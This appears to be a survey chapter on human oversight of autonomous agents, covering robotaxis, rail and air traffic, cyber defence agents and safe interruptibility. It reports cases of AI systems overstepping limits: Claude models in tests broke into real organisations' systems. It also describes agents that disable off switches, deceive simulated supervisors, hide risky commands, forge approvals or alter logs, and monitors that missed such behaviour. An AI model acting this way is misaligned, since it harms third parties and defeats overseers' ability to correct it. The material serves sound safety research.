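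City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. They also said people had to move more than 60 vehicles by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes.

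Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is hard for a service that treats each car as independent.

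Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but partly by removing a human check. The check may have been of little use at most junctions, but Waymo would need evidence of that from the requests, such as how often a person told a car not to go.

These services will keep encountering rare situations as they grow. Waymo had deployed driverless cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

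It isn't clear how much of this concerns reinforcement learning, because Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox don't say in their letters to the senator whether they used it to train any part of their driving software. The incidents are good evidence about people supervising autonomous vehicles, and the takeover calculations are the same however the software was trained. But the incidents can't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning would ask for help at better or worse moments than other software would.

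### Trains and aircraft

Reinforcement learning has a clearer role in railway research. When a train runs late or a track closes, a dispatcher has to decide which trains wait and which take another route. Researchers study these decisions with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act together. They often use Flatland, a simulated rail network laid out on a grid.

A dispatcher may have several minutes before a train reaches a junction, but the decision affects many trains. If a train waits six minutes on a busy line and each train behind it can make up only one minute, the delays are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes, or 21 in total. With three options for each of ten trains, there are 59,049 possible plans, so a dispatcher with four minutes can't check whether the agent has found the best one. The dispatcher can compare two or three plans if the software shows how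 each would affect the rest of the network.

Changing one part of an agent's rail plan can make the rest unworkable, as can happen when a doctor follows only part of a treatment plan. If a dispatcher holds one of two trains due to pass at a station, either the agent has to recalculate the whole plan or the dispatcher has to take over every train the change affects.

Air traffic controllers face the same problem, but aircraft can't stop in flight. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 250 metres per second each close a gap of 60 kilometres in two minutes. In that time the controller has to spot the conflict, choose an instruction and radio it to a pilot, who then has to carry it out.

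Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, propose a common approach to railways, air traffic and power grids. It comes from AI4REALNET, a project funded by the European Union and Switzerland. The project uses Flatland for rail and BlueSky, an open-source simulator, for air traffic. The framework allows three ways of dividing the work:

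- **Full human control with AI assistance.** The AI draws attention to important information and may suggest good options, but a person carries out every action.
- **Joint decision-making.** The person and the AI can both observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI control.** The person directs a set of simple automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in them. If something fails, the system falls back to a lower level of automation, where people can control the details.

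The framework doesn't make explicit how much time that fallback needs. If a region has 60 trains and a dispatcher needs 20 seconds to grasp the situation of each, understanding them all takes 20 minutes, probably on a day that was already difficult before the failure. Handing back a few trains at a time, while the others follow a simple timetable, would be more realistic.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues recognise that air traffic controllers' attention is already scarce. Traffic is growing by about 2% a year, and the number of aircraft controllers can monitor is the main limit on how many an area can handle. One response is to use AI earlier, when planners adjust the flow of flights up to seven days ahead. People then have ample time to review a recommendation, and fewer conflicts reach the controller on the day.

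The worked example in AI4REALNET's framework is GridOptions, a tool already in use in a power-grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. GridOptions belongs to the category of full human control, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable before anyone tries a more autonomous arrangement. They report no trials with train dispatchers or air traffic controllers, so for now the framework is a sensible plan for dividing up the work, without evidence that people in those jobs could take over successfully.

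### One person and a fleet of drones

People overseeing small drones face short deadlines, as in driving, and many vehicles, as in air traffic. Dearstyne and colleagues gave specialists a set of safety questions with separate items on whether a person can take control, on whether that person has the right information, and on automatic failsafes. One specialist planned to show the overseer each drone's proposed path. Another would also show the agent's confidence and the risk of something flying into the drone's path.

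Showing proposed paths is the more useful idea when time is short. Two drones 100 metres apart, flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each, will meet in five seconds. An overseer who needs five seconds to respond will be too late if they learn of the danger from the shrinking distance on the screen. If the screen shows the crossing paths before the drones set off, the overseer has time to change one of them. These were only designs, though, and the specialists hadn't tested them with people overseeing a fleet.

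### Three answers to too little time

Earlier warning gives the person more time to take over but requires the agent to predict further ahead. At 30 metres per second, a ten-second warning means recognising trouble 300 metres away, and many apparent hazards at that distance will turn out to be harmless. Drivers may then dismiss a real request as another false alarm. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, but worsen when it becomes much too long. They suggest that the car predict how long the driver will take and add a margin. This is promising, but a wrong prediction would hurt the slow drivers it is meant to protect. Earlier warning has fewer drawbacks in rail and air traffic, where timetables and flight plans make many conflicts predictable.

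**A safe fallback**, such as stopping, removes the need for a person to respond in time. But it ends the journey and can shift the danger to other people, as happened with the blocked ambulance in San Francisco. Stopping may be safe for one car on a quiet street but unsafe when hundreds of cars do it together, so companies need to test their fallbacks on the whole fleet. Aircraft need a different fallback, such as a holding pattern that keeps them clear of other traffic.

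**Removing the person from the immediate loop** is the only one of these answers that works when a second or less remains. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself before it struck a student, who reported minor injuries. Asking the remote worker a question before the collision would have been useless. According to the NTSB, the worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

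This gives up the chance that a person will catch what the software has missed, as an attentive driver in Tempe probably could have. Waymo's figures suggest that the trade-off can be worthwhile. The company reports in its letter to the senator that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it doesn't count illegally passed school buses or delayed ambulances. People still have to find and correct such faults through testing, monitoring and recalls, which take much longer than a driver takes to brake. Eleven months after the school-bus recall, the regulator was still trying to find out whether the repair had worked.

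## Overseeing cyber defence agents that act faster than people

A cyber defence agent watches a computer network for intruders and acts against them, for example by disconnecting an infected machine. Some attacks spread before a person can read the alert. People can still control the agent's response if they decide beforehand which actions it may take alone, on which machines, for how long, and how to reverse them.

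### Authority granted in advance

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that runs computer services, measures a system's autonomy by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By this measure, an agent that chooses its own diagnostic searches may be very capable and still have no authority to change anything. An organisation can therefore limit an agent's authority without making the agent less capable.

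Lohn, Knack and colleagues point out in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023) that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. If an intruder reaches a new machine every two minutes and approval takes ten, the intruder gains five machines during the wait. But copying large files takes time, and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection, so people can still make many of the decisions.

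A hospital might let its agent disconnect any office laptop for up to 30 minutes, with no more than five disconnected at once. Limiting the agent to office laptops keeps it away from intensive care. The cap stops a faulty agent from disconnecting every office laptop, and the time limit reverses mistakes that nobody notices, provided the agent can't renew it. However, an infected laptop will also reconnect if no analyst responds within 30 minutes.

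*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a similar division of labour between a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, software close to each component responds at once according to rules, while in the slow loop a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network, combines information from many systems and takes longer to decide. The system's owner sets the thresholds at which the fast loop acts.

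### Learning to defend a simulated network

Agents can't practise on a live network under attack, so they train in simulators. The best known come from the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. In the fourth, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends a simulated company network for 500 steps while a scripted attacker tries to disrupt it and simulated staff try to work. The agents see only signs of an attack, not which machines the attacker controls.

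*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of this challenge, explains that analysing a machine takes two steps, removing a malicious program three, and restoring a machine from a clean copy five. The team loses points when staff can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a disruptive action. It loses one more point for each command to restore a machine.

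Small numbers in the reward can have large effects on a real organisation. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the agent loses the 2 points at every step while a machine is compromised, and an intruder would stay for five more steps. Restoring the machine loses 1.1 points, including the missed bonus, but avoids losing 10 if the intruder is real. Ignoring discounting, the agent will restore any machine with an estimated chance of compromise above 11%, whether it is a receptionist's laptop or a server that holds medication records.

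Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code is public, and found average scores of about −191 and −131 respectively. Both lost about six times as many points against an attacker that focused more on disruption. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about six points. That is larger than the gap between the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard, which was less than five points. An organisation choosing between two defenders would need repeated runs against several kinds of attacker.

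### From the simulator to a live network

Hicks and colleagues, who include researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Security Agency, drew on a workshop with 25 specialists. They divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The simulated network, users and attackers may be unrealistic, or the designers may have poorly translated the problem into states, actions and rewards.

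A common fault in simulators is the "magic" observation, such as a signal that directly reveals whether a machine is compromised. An agent that relies on it will fail on a real network, where defenders have only incomplete logs and alerts. Many simulators also make attackers, staff and defenders take turns, although on a real network they act at the same time. Simulated episodes end and the network resets, but a real intruder may wait months before attacking. If the simulated staff are too simple, the agent may learn a defence that stops attackers but also disrupts ordinary work.

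Many agents also have a fixed number of inputs and actions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), an expert analysis from the US Army Cyber Institute, notes that such an agent needs retraining before it can defend a network of a different size. A hospital that adds a ward may therefore need to retrain its agent and have it approved again.

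The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tried to move an agent from a simulator to a real system as part of its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. According to Hicks and colleagues, this had some success but took a great deal of engineering. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation using a defender that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Many organisations already use fixed rules that disconnect or reinstall machines without asking anyone. But nobody can read a learned policy to see in advance what will trigger these actions, which is a good reason to give it narrower authority at first.

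### Whether to disconnect a hospital server

Suppose an agent suspects that an intruder controls a hospital server, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check. Disconnecting the server at once may stop the intruder, but it may also interrupt care for nothing. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real, q the chance that a real intruder spreads during the check, L the harm if that happens, and C the harm of disconnecting the server during the check. A real intrusion would force the hospital to disconnect the server anyway, so C matters mainly when the alarm is false. The agent should act first if:

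$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,C$$

Harm can be expressed as an equivalent number of minutes without an ordinary office server. If p is 10%, q is 20% and L is 2,000 minutes, the expected harm from waiting is 40 minutes. The expected harm from disconnecting an office server for ten minutes is 9 minutes, so the agent should disconnect it at once. If the server holds medication records and the hospital considers each minute without it 20 times as bad, the expected harm from disconnecting it is 180 minutes. The agent should then wait, although its evidence of an intruder is the same.

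A third option may be better than either. The agent could block the server's connections to the internet and to other servers but leave the wards connected. If that cuts the chance of spread to 4% and does only 2 minutes' worth of harm when the alarm is false, its expected harm is about 10.

Faster review helps whichever option the hospital chooses. If the analyst needs an hour instead of ten minutes, and the risk of spread stays the same in each ten-minute period, the harm from waiting rises from 40 to about 148 and the harm from wrongly disconnecting the medication server rises from 180 to 1,080. These figures are invented, and a hospital could only estimate its own roughly. Doctors and nurses should help make those estimates, since security staff may not know what happens on a ward when the medication records disappear. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes software that ranks responses by how well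 they contain an attack, how much they disrupt the business and what they cost to carry out. In a hospital, deciding how much weight to give disruption in such a ranking requires clinical judgement.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and cost of delay

People can use the same reasoning to assign each kind of action to one of three arrangements. Under prior approval, the agent acts only after a person agrees. Under notice with a veto, the agent announces the action and carries it out after a short countdown unless someone objects. Under later review, the agent acts at once and people check the action afterwards.

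| Action | Can people undo it? | Cost of delay | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a machine | Nothing to undo | Moderate | Later review |
| Disconnect an office laptop for 30 minutes | Yes, quickly | High | Later review |
| Block a server's outside connections but keep wards connected | Yes, quickly | High | Later review, with an immediate alert |
| Suspend a staff member's account | Yes, but it may interrupt urgent work | Moderate | Notice with a two-minute veto |
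| Disconnect the medication server | The connection, but not missed care | High | Prior approval, with outside connections blocked meanwhile |
| Wipe and restore a laptop | Not if files or evidence are lost | Low once disconnected | Prior approval |
| Close an alert as harmless | Only if someone looks again | High if the attack is real | Prior approval, or later review for minor alerts |

The order of an agent's actions matters as much as how each one is overseen. Wiping an infected laptop looks urgent while the laptop is connected to the network, but much less so once the agent has disconnected it. A quick, reversible action can give people time to consider an irreversible one.

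Reversible actions can still do harm in large numbers, so each arrangement also needs a cap on how many the agent can take. An intruder who knows the rules might set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect healthy machines. Lohn and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can make AI systems, including reinforcement learning agents, choose wrongly by manipulating their inputs.

Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, so the risk of letting software do it is easy to overlook. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation that used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 cases, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the software could disconnect machines and close alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews fell from 76 a day to six. But the defence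 contained only 17 cases, because the software had closed some real attacks as harmless. About two of the 16 actions it took each day were also wrongful. A hospital could keep much of the speed by letting such software disconnect laptops but not close serious alerts.

Human approval can also be too quick to be a meaningful check. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system in which a reinforcement learning policy chooses how to investigate an alert and a language model explains the result. The policy can't reach a verdict without evidence from at least two sources, and a person must approve any change to the network. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds, which leaves a person very little time to read the evidence, let alone ask what the affected machine is used for.

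### Whether people's commands get through

Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts in government, industry and universities about what a trustworthy system would need. Operators must be able to redirect or stop it, see enough to understand the situation, and check its decisions afterwards from its logs. Dotterrer and colleagues add that operators can't easily trust an agent whose decisions are hidden in a neural network. They describe a vicious circle in which organisations delay using agents they don't trust, and so never gain the experience to write good rules for them. An organisation can break this circle by starting the agent on easily reversible actions, where mistakes do little harm, and widening its authority as evidence accumulates.

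Redirecting an agent is harder than it sounds. Rice and colleagues tested this in CAGE 4 with a scripted rule in place of a human supervisor. The rule was given accurate information about which machines the attacker held, and it ordered the agents to restore them. The simulator silently discards any command sent to an agent still busy with an earlier action. Against the disruptive attacker, KEEP's agents carried out only 60.5% of the rule's commands, and H-MARL's carried out 35.8%.

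When the rule waited until an agent was free, the agents carried out about 99% of its commands. Waiting raised the average score by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. Against the usual attacker, H-MARL scored 24 points lower with badly timed supervision than with none. Much of that loss came from the scoring system, which deducts a point for a restore command even if the simulator discards it.

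The discarded commands fail in the same way as the nurse's stop button that never reaches the pump. The simulator's log also records each discarded command as the agent doing nothing, so a reviewer would see no trace of the supervisor's order. A real control screen should show whether a command is waiting, running or finished, and an order to stop should take effect even when the agent is busy. The experiment didn't involve people, who might notice that a command had failed and send it again.

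### Protecting the overseers from attack

In cyber defence, the opponent may attack the people and equipment that control the agent. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight creates new targets and needs protection like any other part of a computer system. The paper, led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies a standard checklist of threats to the four conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues.

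An attacker who secretly alters an agent's behaviour takes away the overseer's epistemic access, because the overseer no longer understands the agent correctly. Flooding the overseer's network with traffic can remove causal power by preventing commands from arriving. Threats undermine self-control, and bribes undermine fitting intentions. An attacker can also pose as the overseer by using a stolen password. Ditz and colleagues also consider an agent that obtains the overseer's password and approves its own actions, or that hides forbidden actions by altering the logs.

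If an attacker cuts analysts off from the agent, a rule requiring their prior approval stops it from acting, while a rule that only lets them veto announced actions allows every one to go ahead. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do when it loses contact with its overseers. For example, it could allow the agent only to disconnect office laptops for short periods until contact returns. It also makes sense to require two people to approve any expansion of the agent's authority, and to store logs where neither the agent nor a single analyst can change them.

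Ditz and colleagues worked from a general model of oversight, so their list is a starting point and doesn't show which attacks are most likely. They recommend monitoring the oversight system itself for intruders. If a hospital uses the same defence agent for this monitoring, an attacker who deceives the agent may also hide the attack from the people supposed to correct the agent.

### Tests that reached real systems

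Setting limits in advance also requires knowing what the agent is connected to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude language models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The tests involved attack rather than defence. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network and was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open.

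The people running the tests had not verified several things:

- **Isolation.** Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, nobody checked every route to the internet beforehand.
- **Scope.** The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They described the environment, wrongly, instead of forbidding anything.
- **Targets.** One fictional company shared its name with a real one. In some runs the model couldn't reach its intended target, so it looked for others.
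- **A way to stop.** One model broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't.

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but nobody was watching live. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. In August, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

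In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but continued in most replays. Checking the isolation would not have corrected this behaviour, but Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents.

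Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the task can be solved, to include instructions on what is off limits, and to monitor the run in real time. According to DIGIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly tells organisations not to rely on written instructions alone and to name the people responsible for an agent.

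When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, one that read the models' written reasoning missed the most serious case because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Network traffic also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate test in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and staff discovered the problem through unusual data transfers.

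A defence agent's permissions can also be based on wrong information about the network. Letting an agent disconnect a hospital's office laptops, for example, relies on the hospital's list of those laptops being correct. If a ward has started using one of them to display patients' heart rhythms, the agent could disconnect it without breaking any rule. Someone therefore has to compare the list with what is actually connected before the agent starts work and whenever the network changes.

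## How learning agents respond to being overridden

Overriding an agent's action does not change its policy if the policy is frozen, but if the agent is still learning, the override enters its training data. The agent may then learn to avoid situations in which people step in, to seek them out, or to act as if nobody had stepped in. Which of these it learns depends largely on choices that engineers make before training, such as the learning rule and what the software records when a person takes over.

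### Blocking, replacing and stopping

If a dosing agent orders a large increase in a vasopressor, the doctor can block the order and keep the current dose, order a smaller increase instead, or stop the agent and take over the whole treatment.

How an override affects an agent's learning depends on how the software records it. If the doctor gives 5 units of a drug instead of the 10 the agent ordered and the patient recovers, the software should pair the recovery with the 5. A log that pairs it with the 10 teaches the agent that 10 was a good dose. If the doctor stops the agent and the software treats the stop as the end of the episode, the agent receives none of the later rewards, so being stopped looks like a loss even when the patient does well.

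### Blocking dangerous actions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to do something dangerous before it can learn not to. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a way to avoid this in Atari games. A person watched the agent for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and the researchers trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting how the agent learned the game. An ordinary agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Once an agent avoids a disaster, it stops seeing examples of it and can forget to avoid it.

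The method needed too much human labour for harder problems. Suppose the learned blocker needs 1,000 examples of a dangerous action, and the agent attempts one every 10,000 steps. Someone has to watch 10 million steps, which takes about 2,800 hours at one second per step. The blocker can also miss some dangerous actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, note that in Saunders and colleagues' work the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the blocker.

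A formal shield relies on proof instead of examples. Engineers write a safety rule and a model of how the world can respond to each action. The software then permits an action only if it can verify that the rule will still hold afterwards and that a safe next action will remain. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the car is 50 metres from an obstacle, another second at full speed would leave only 30 metres, so the shield has to make it brake now. A check for collisions within the next second would not detect this danger.

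A shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. With 60 metres to go, the same shield would allow another second at full speed, since the remaining 40 metres would be enough to stop. But on a wet road, where the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it would need 50 metres. Nobody has a model of sepsis accurate enough to verify that a dose will keep a patient alive, though a hospital could enforce a fixed maximum infusion rate. Learned blockers suit harms that people can recognise but can't write down as a rule, if an occasional miss is tolerable.

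### Safe interruptibility

Blocking an action prevents immediate harm, but the agent may also learn from the block. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Based on these rewards alone, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and the person only wanted to keep it dry.

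An agent is safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to cause them. Orseau and Armstrong's formal version treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it isn't part of the task. If π is the agent's own policy, the policy it actually follows is:

$$\pi_{\text{followed}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s)$$

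A person or system may call for an interruption, with a probability that depends on the current state. At each step, the agent has some probability of obeying the call, which means switching to a set behaviour such as standing still. The agent is safely interruptible if, under any rule for interrupting it, the probability of obeying can rise towards 1 while the policy it follows when not interrupted becomes as good as the best policy for the original task. After many interruptions, such an agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again.

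This definition assumes that the reward is correct and that the agent has nothing to learn from interruptions. These assumptions suit the robot in the rain, but they suit a dosing agent much less well because a doctor who blocks a dose is often right about something the reward leaves out.

### Why Q-learning ignores an interruption and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for estimating Q. They move each estimate toward slightly different targets:

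$$\text{Q-learning: } R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a) \qquad \text{Sarsa: } R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$$

In the last term, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not anyone takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken there, even if a person chose it.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive straight down a corridor for a reward of 6, but a person stops it on half of those trips, leaving it with 0. It can also take a detour, disable the switch that lets people stop it, and get a reward of 4. Discounting doesn't matter here.

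An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives disables the switch, because the detour earns it 4 and the corridor earns it an average of 3. It would do so whenever people stopped more than a third of its trips, so closer supervision gives it more reason to disable the switch. Sarsa also takes the detour, because the action that followed in the corridor was "stop" half the time and it therefore values the corridor at 3.

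The Q-learning robot learns that driving on in the corridor earns 6 and stopping there earns 0. It values the corridor at 6, the higher of the two, so it drives straight on. It earns an average of only 3 per trip, one less than it could have, but it leaves the switch alone.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When a person interrupts, the algorithm uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in its calculation, instead of the action that followed. Once it has learned to drive on, it too values the corridor at 6.

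Q-learning is unaffected by the interruption only if the software records the action in the corridor as "stop". If it records the robot's own choice, "drive on", then driving on appears to earn 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, so Q-learning will value the corridor at 3 and the robot will learn to disable the switch. A reviewer who checked the algorithm but not the logging code could therefore approve the wrong behaviour.

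### What the learner is trying to satisfy

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis to other ways of changing an agent's actions. Their modified-action decision process adds one element to the usual states, actions and rewards, namely the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This probability can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe an overseer who tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act. It can also describe a worn motor or a rule that forbids certain actions.

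Langlois and Everitt show that an agent's response to these changes depends on the objective its algorithm satisfies in the long run, not on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Their "virtual Sarsa", which works like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version, is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Both solve the task as it would be if every chosen action took effect. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, solve the task with the overseer intervening. Ordinary Sarsa, which the paper calls "empirical", allows for interruptions at later steps but ignores one at the current step.

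In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. It could complete the task properly or earn one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

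Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat and lost 3 points. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where it cheated without supervision for 1 point. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which deceived the supervisor by behaving well in the simulation and then cheating in reality for 3 points. A developer choosing by score would have picked this agent. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. According to Langlois and Everitt, the two lowest scorers are arguably the most useful, because they cheat openly and so reveal that the reward is wrong.

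The four learners were also tested on two small grids. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent on the way to its goal unless it had disabled its off switch. In the second, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward. Many of its moves then became random, and it struggled to reach the goal.

| Learner | On-policy? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
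| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | No |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested learning agents in one environment where a supervisor could interrupt them and another where drinking whisky made their moves mostly random. No agent did well in both. Q-learning doesn't account for the interruptions or the random moves, because in both cases something other than the agent's policy chose the action. As a result, it doesn't learn to avoid the whisky, even though drinking it impairs the agent.

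Designers can sometimes get an agent to adapt to faults but not to overrides by choosing which action the software logs. In the whisky example, if the software records the move the agent intended while drunk, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For a dosing agent, the software would record the ordered dose when a worn pump delivers too little, and the dose actually given when a doctor overrides the order. The software must be able to tell a fault from an override, and the method fails if the interference depends on the agent's whole policy, as it did with the supervisor who ran simulations.

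### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store Q in a table and visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. A neural network that estimates Q for millions of similar states doesn't satisfy these conditions. In the off-switch experiment, virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability caused by a fixed learning rate.

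Exploration is a more awkward condition. If the person in the corridor stopped the robot on every trip, it would never earn the 6 and couldn't learn what the corridor is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disobey some calls to stop during training. One schedule that satisfies their proof is:

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. With c = 0.1, it would ignore 0.7%, but it would also explore the forbidden actions more slowly. Both rates are too high for a stop button on an infusion pump. The agent would have to explore in a simulator, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is realistic.

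Sometimes people want the agent to take interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it might start a two-hour job at 1:55. They do not solve this case and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

When several agents learn together, one might learn to prevent people from interrupting another, even if each agent is safely interruptible by itself. Suppose people often halt one warehouse robot in a narrow aisle, and a second robot learns to go another way because the aisle is blocked. Nobody overrode the second robot's action, so even Q-learning treats the halted robot as part of the environment. If the second robot could keep people away from the first one's switch, it might learn to do so.

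Language-model agents often learn by policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when high reward follows it. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if the user stops it. Users stop 40% of runs in which the agent announces a risky command and 10% of runs in which it doesn't, and all other runs succeed. The average reward is 0.6 when the agent announces the command and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training favours not announcing it.

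Developers could drop the stopped runs from the training data. Both habits would then earn 1, and the agent would have no reason to hide the command. But the data would not show that the command was risky. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is itself likely to introduce a bias.

None of these results shows that more capable agents must resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, which allows lapses as long as they become rare. Nobody could build that agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that sufficiently intelligent reward-seekers will always resist being switched off. The off-switch game supports a similar conclusion by making the agent uncertain about what people want, whereas safe interruptibility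 prevents interruptions from influencing what the agent learns.

### Learning from human takeovers

Robotics researchers usually want agents to learn from overrides. When a person takes over a robot arm that is about to drop a plug, the takeover shows that something was wrong and demonstrates a way to fix it. It is difficult to use that information without teaching the robot to avoid people or depend on them.

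One approach is to penalise the robot whenever a person takes over. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that does this. The penalty works well if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing the task better, but it would also encourage the robot to hide its mistakes or disable the controls if it could.

A subtler problem is that a successful takeover can lead an agent to overvalue the mistake that made it necessary. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for inserting a plug, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. After a good grasp, it finishes in 5 steps, so the grasp is worth about 0.95. After a bad grasp, a person takes over and finishes in 15 steps, so that grasp is worth about 0.86. The robot's estimates for the two grasps therefore differ by only about 0.09, even though the bad one would have earned nothing without the person's help.

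The estimate of 0.86 for the bad grasp would be right for a robot that could recover from it as well as the person can. This robot can't yet, so the estimate makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects such estimates in two stages. First, a small model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, and the software looks for a drop in progress before the takeover. Second, the software compares the value of the person's action at the moment of takeover with the value of the action the robot would have taken. For example, if it rates the robot's action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.6, it lowers the learning targets for the faulty stretch by up to 0.2, with the largest reductions near the end.

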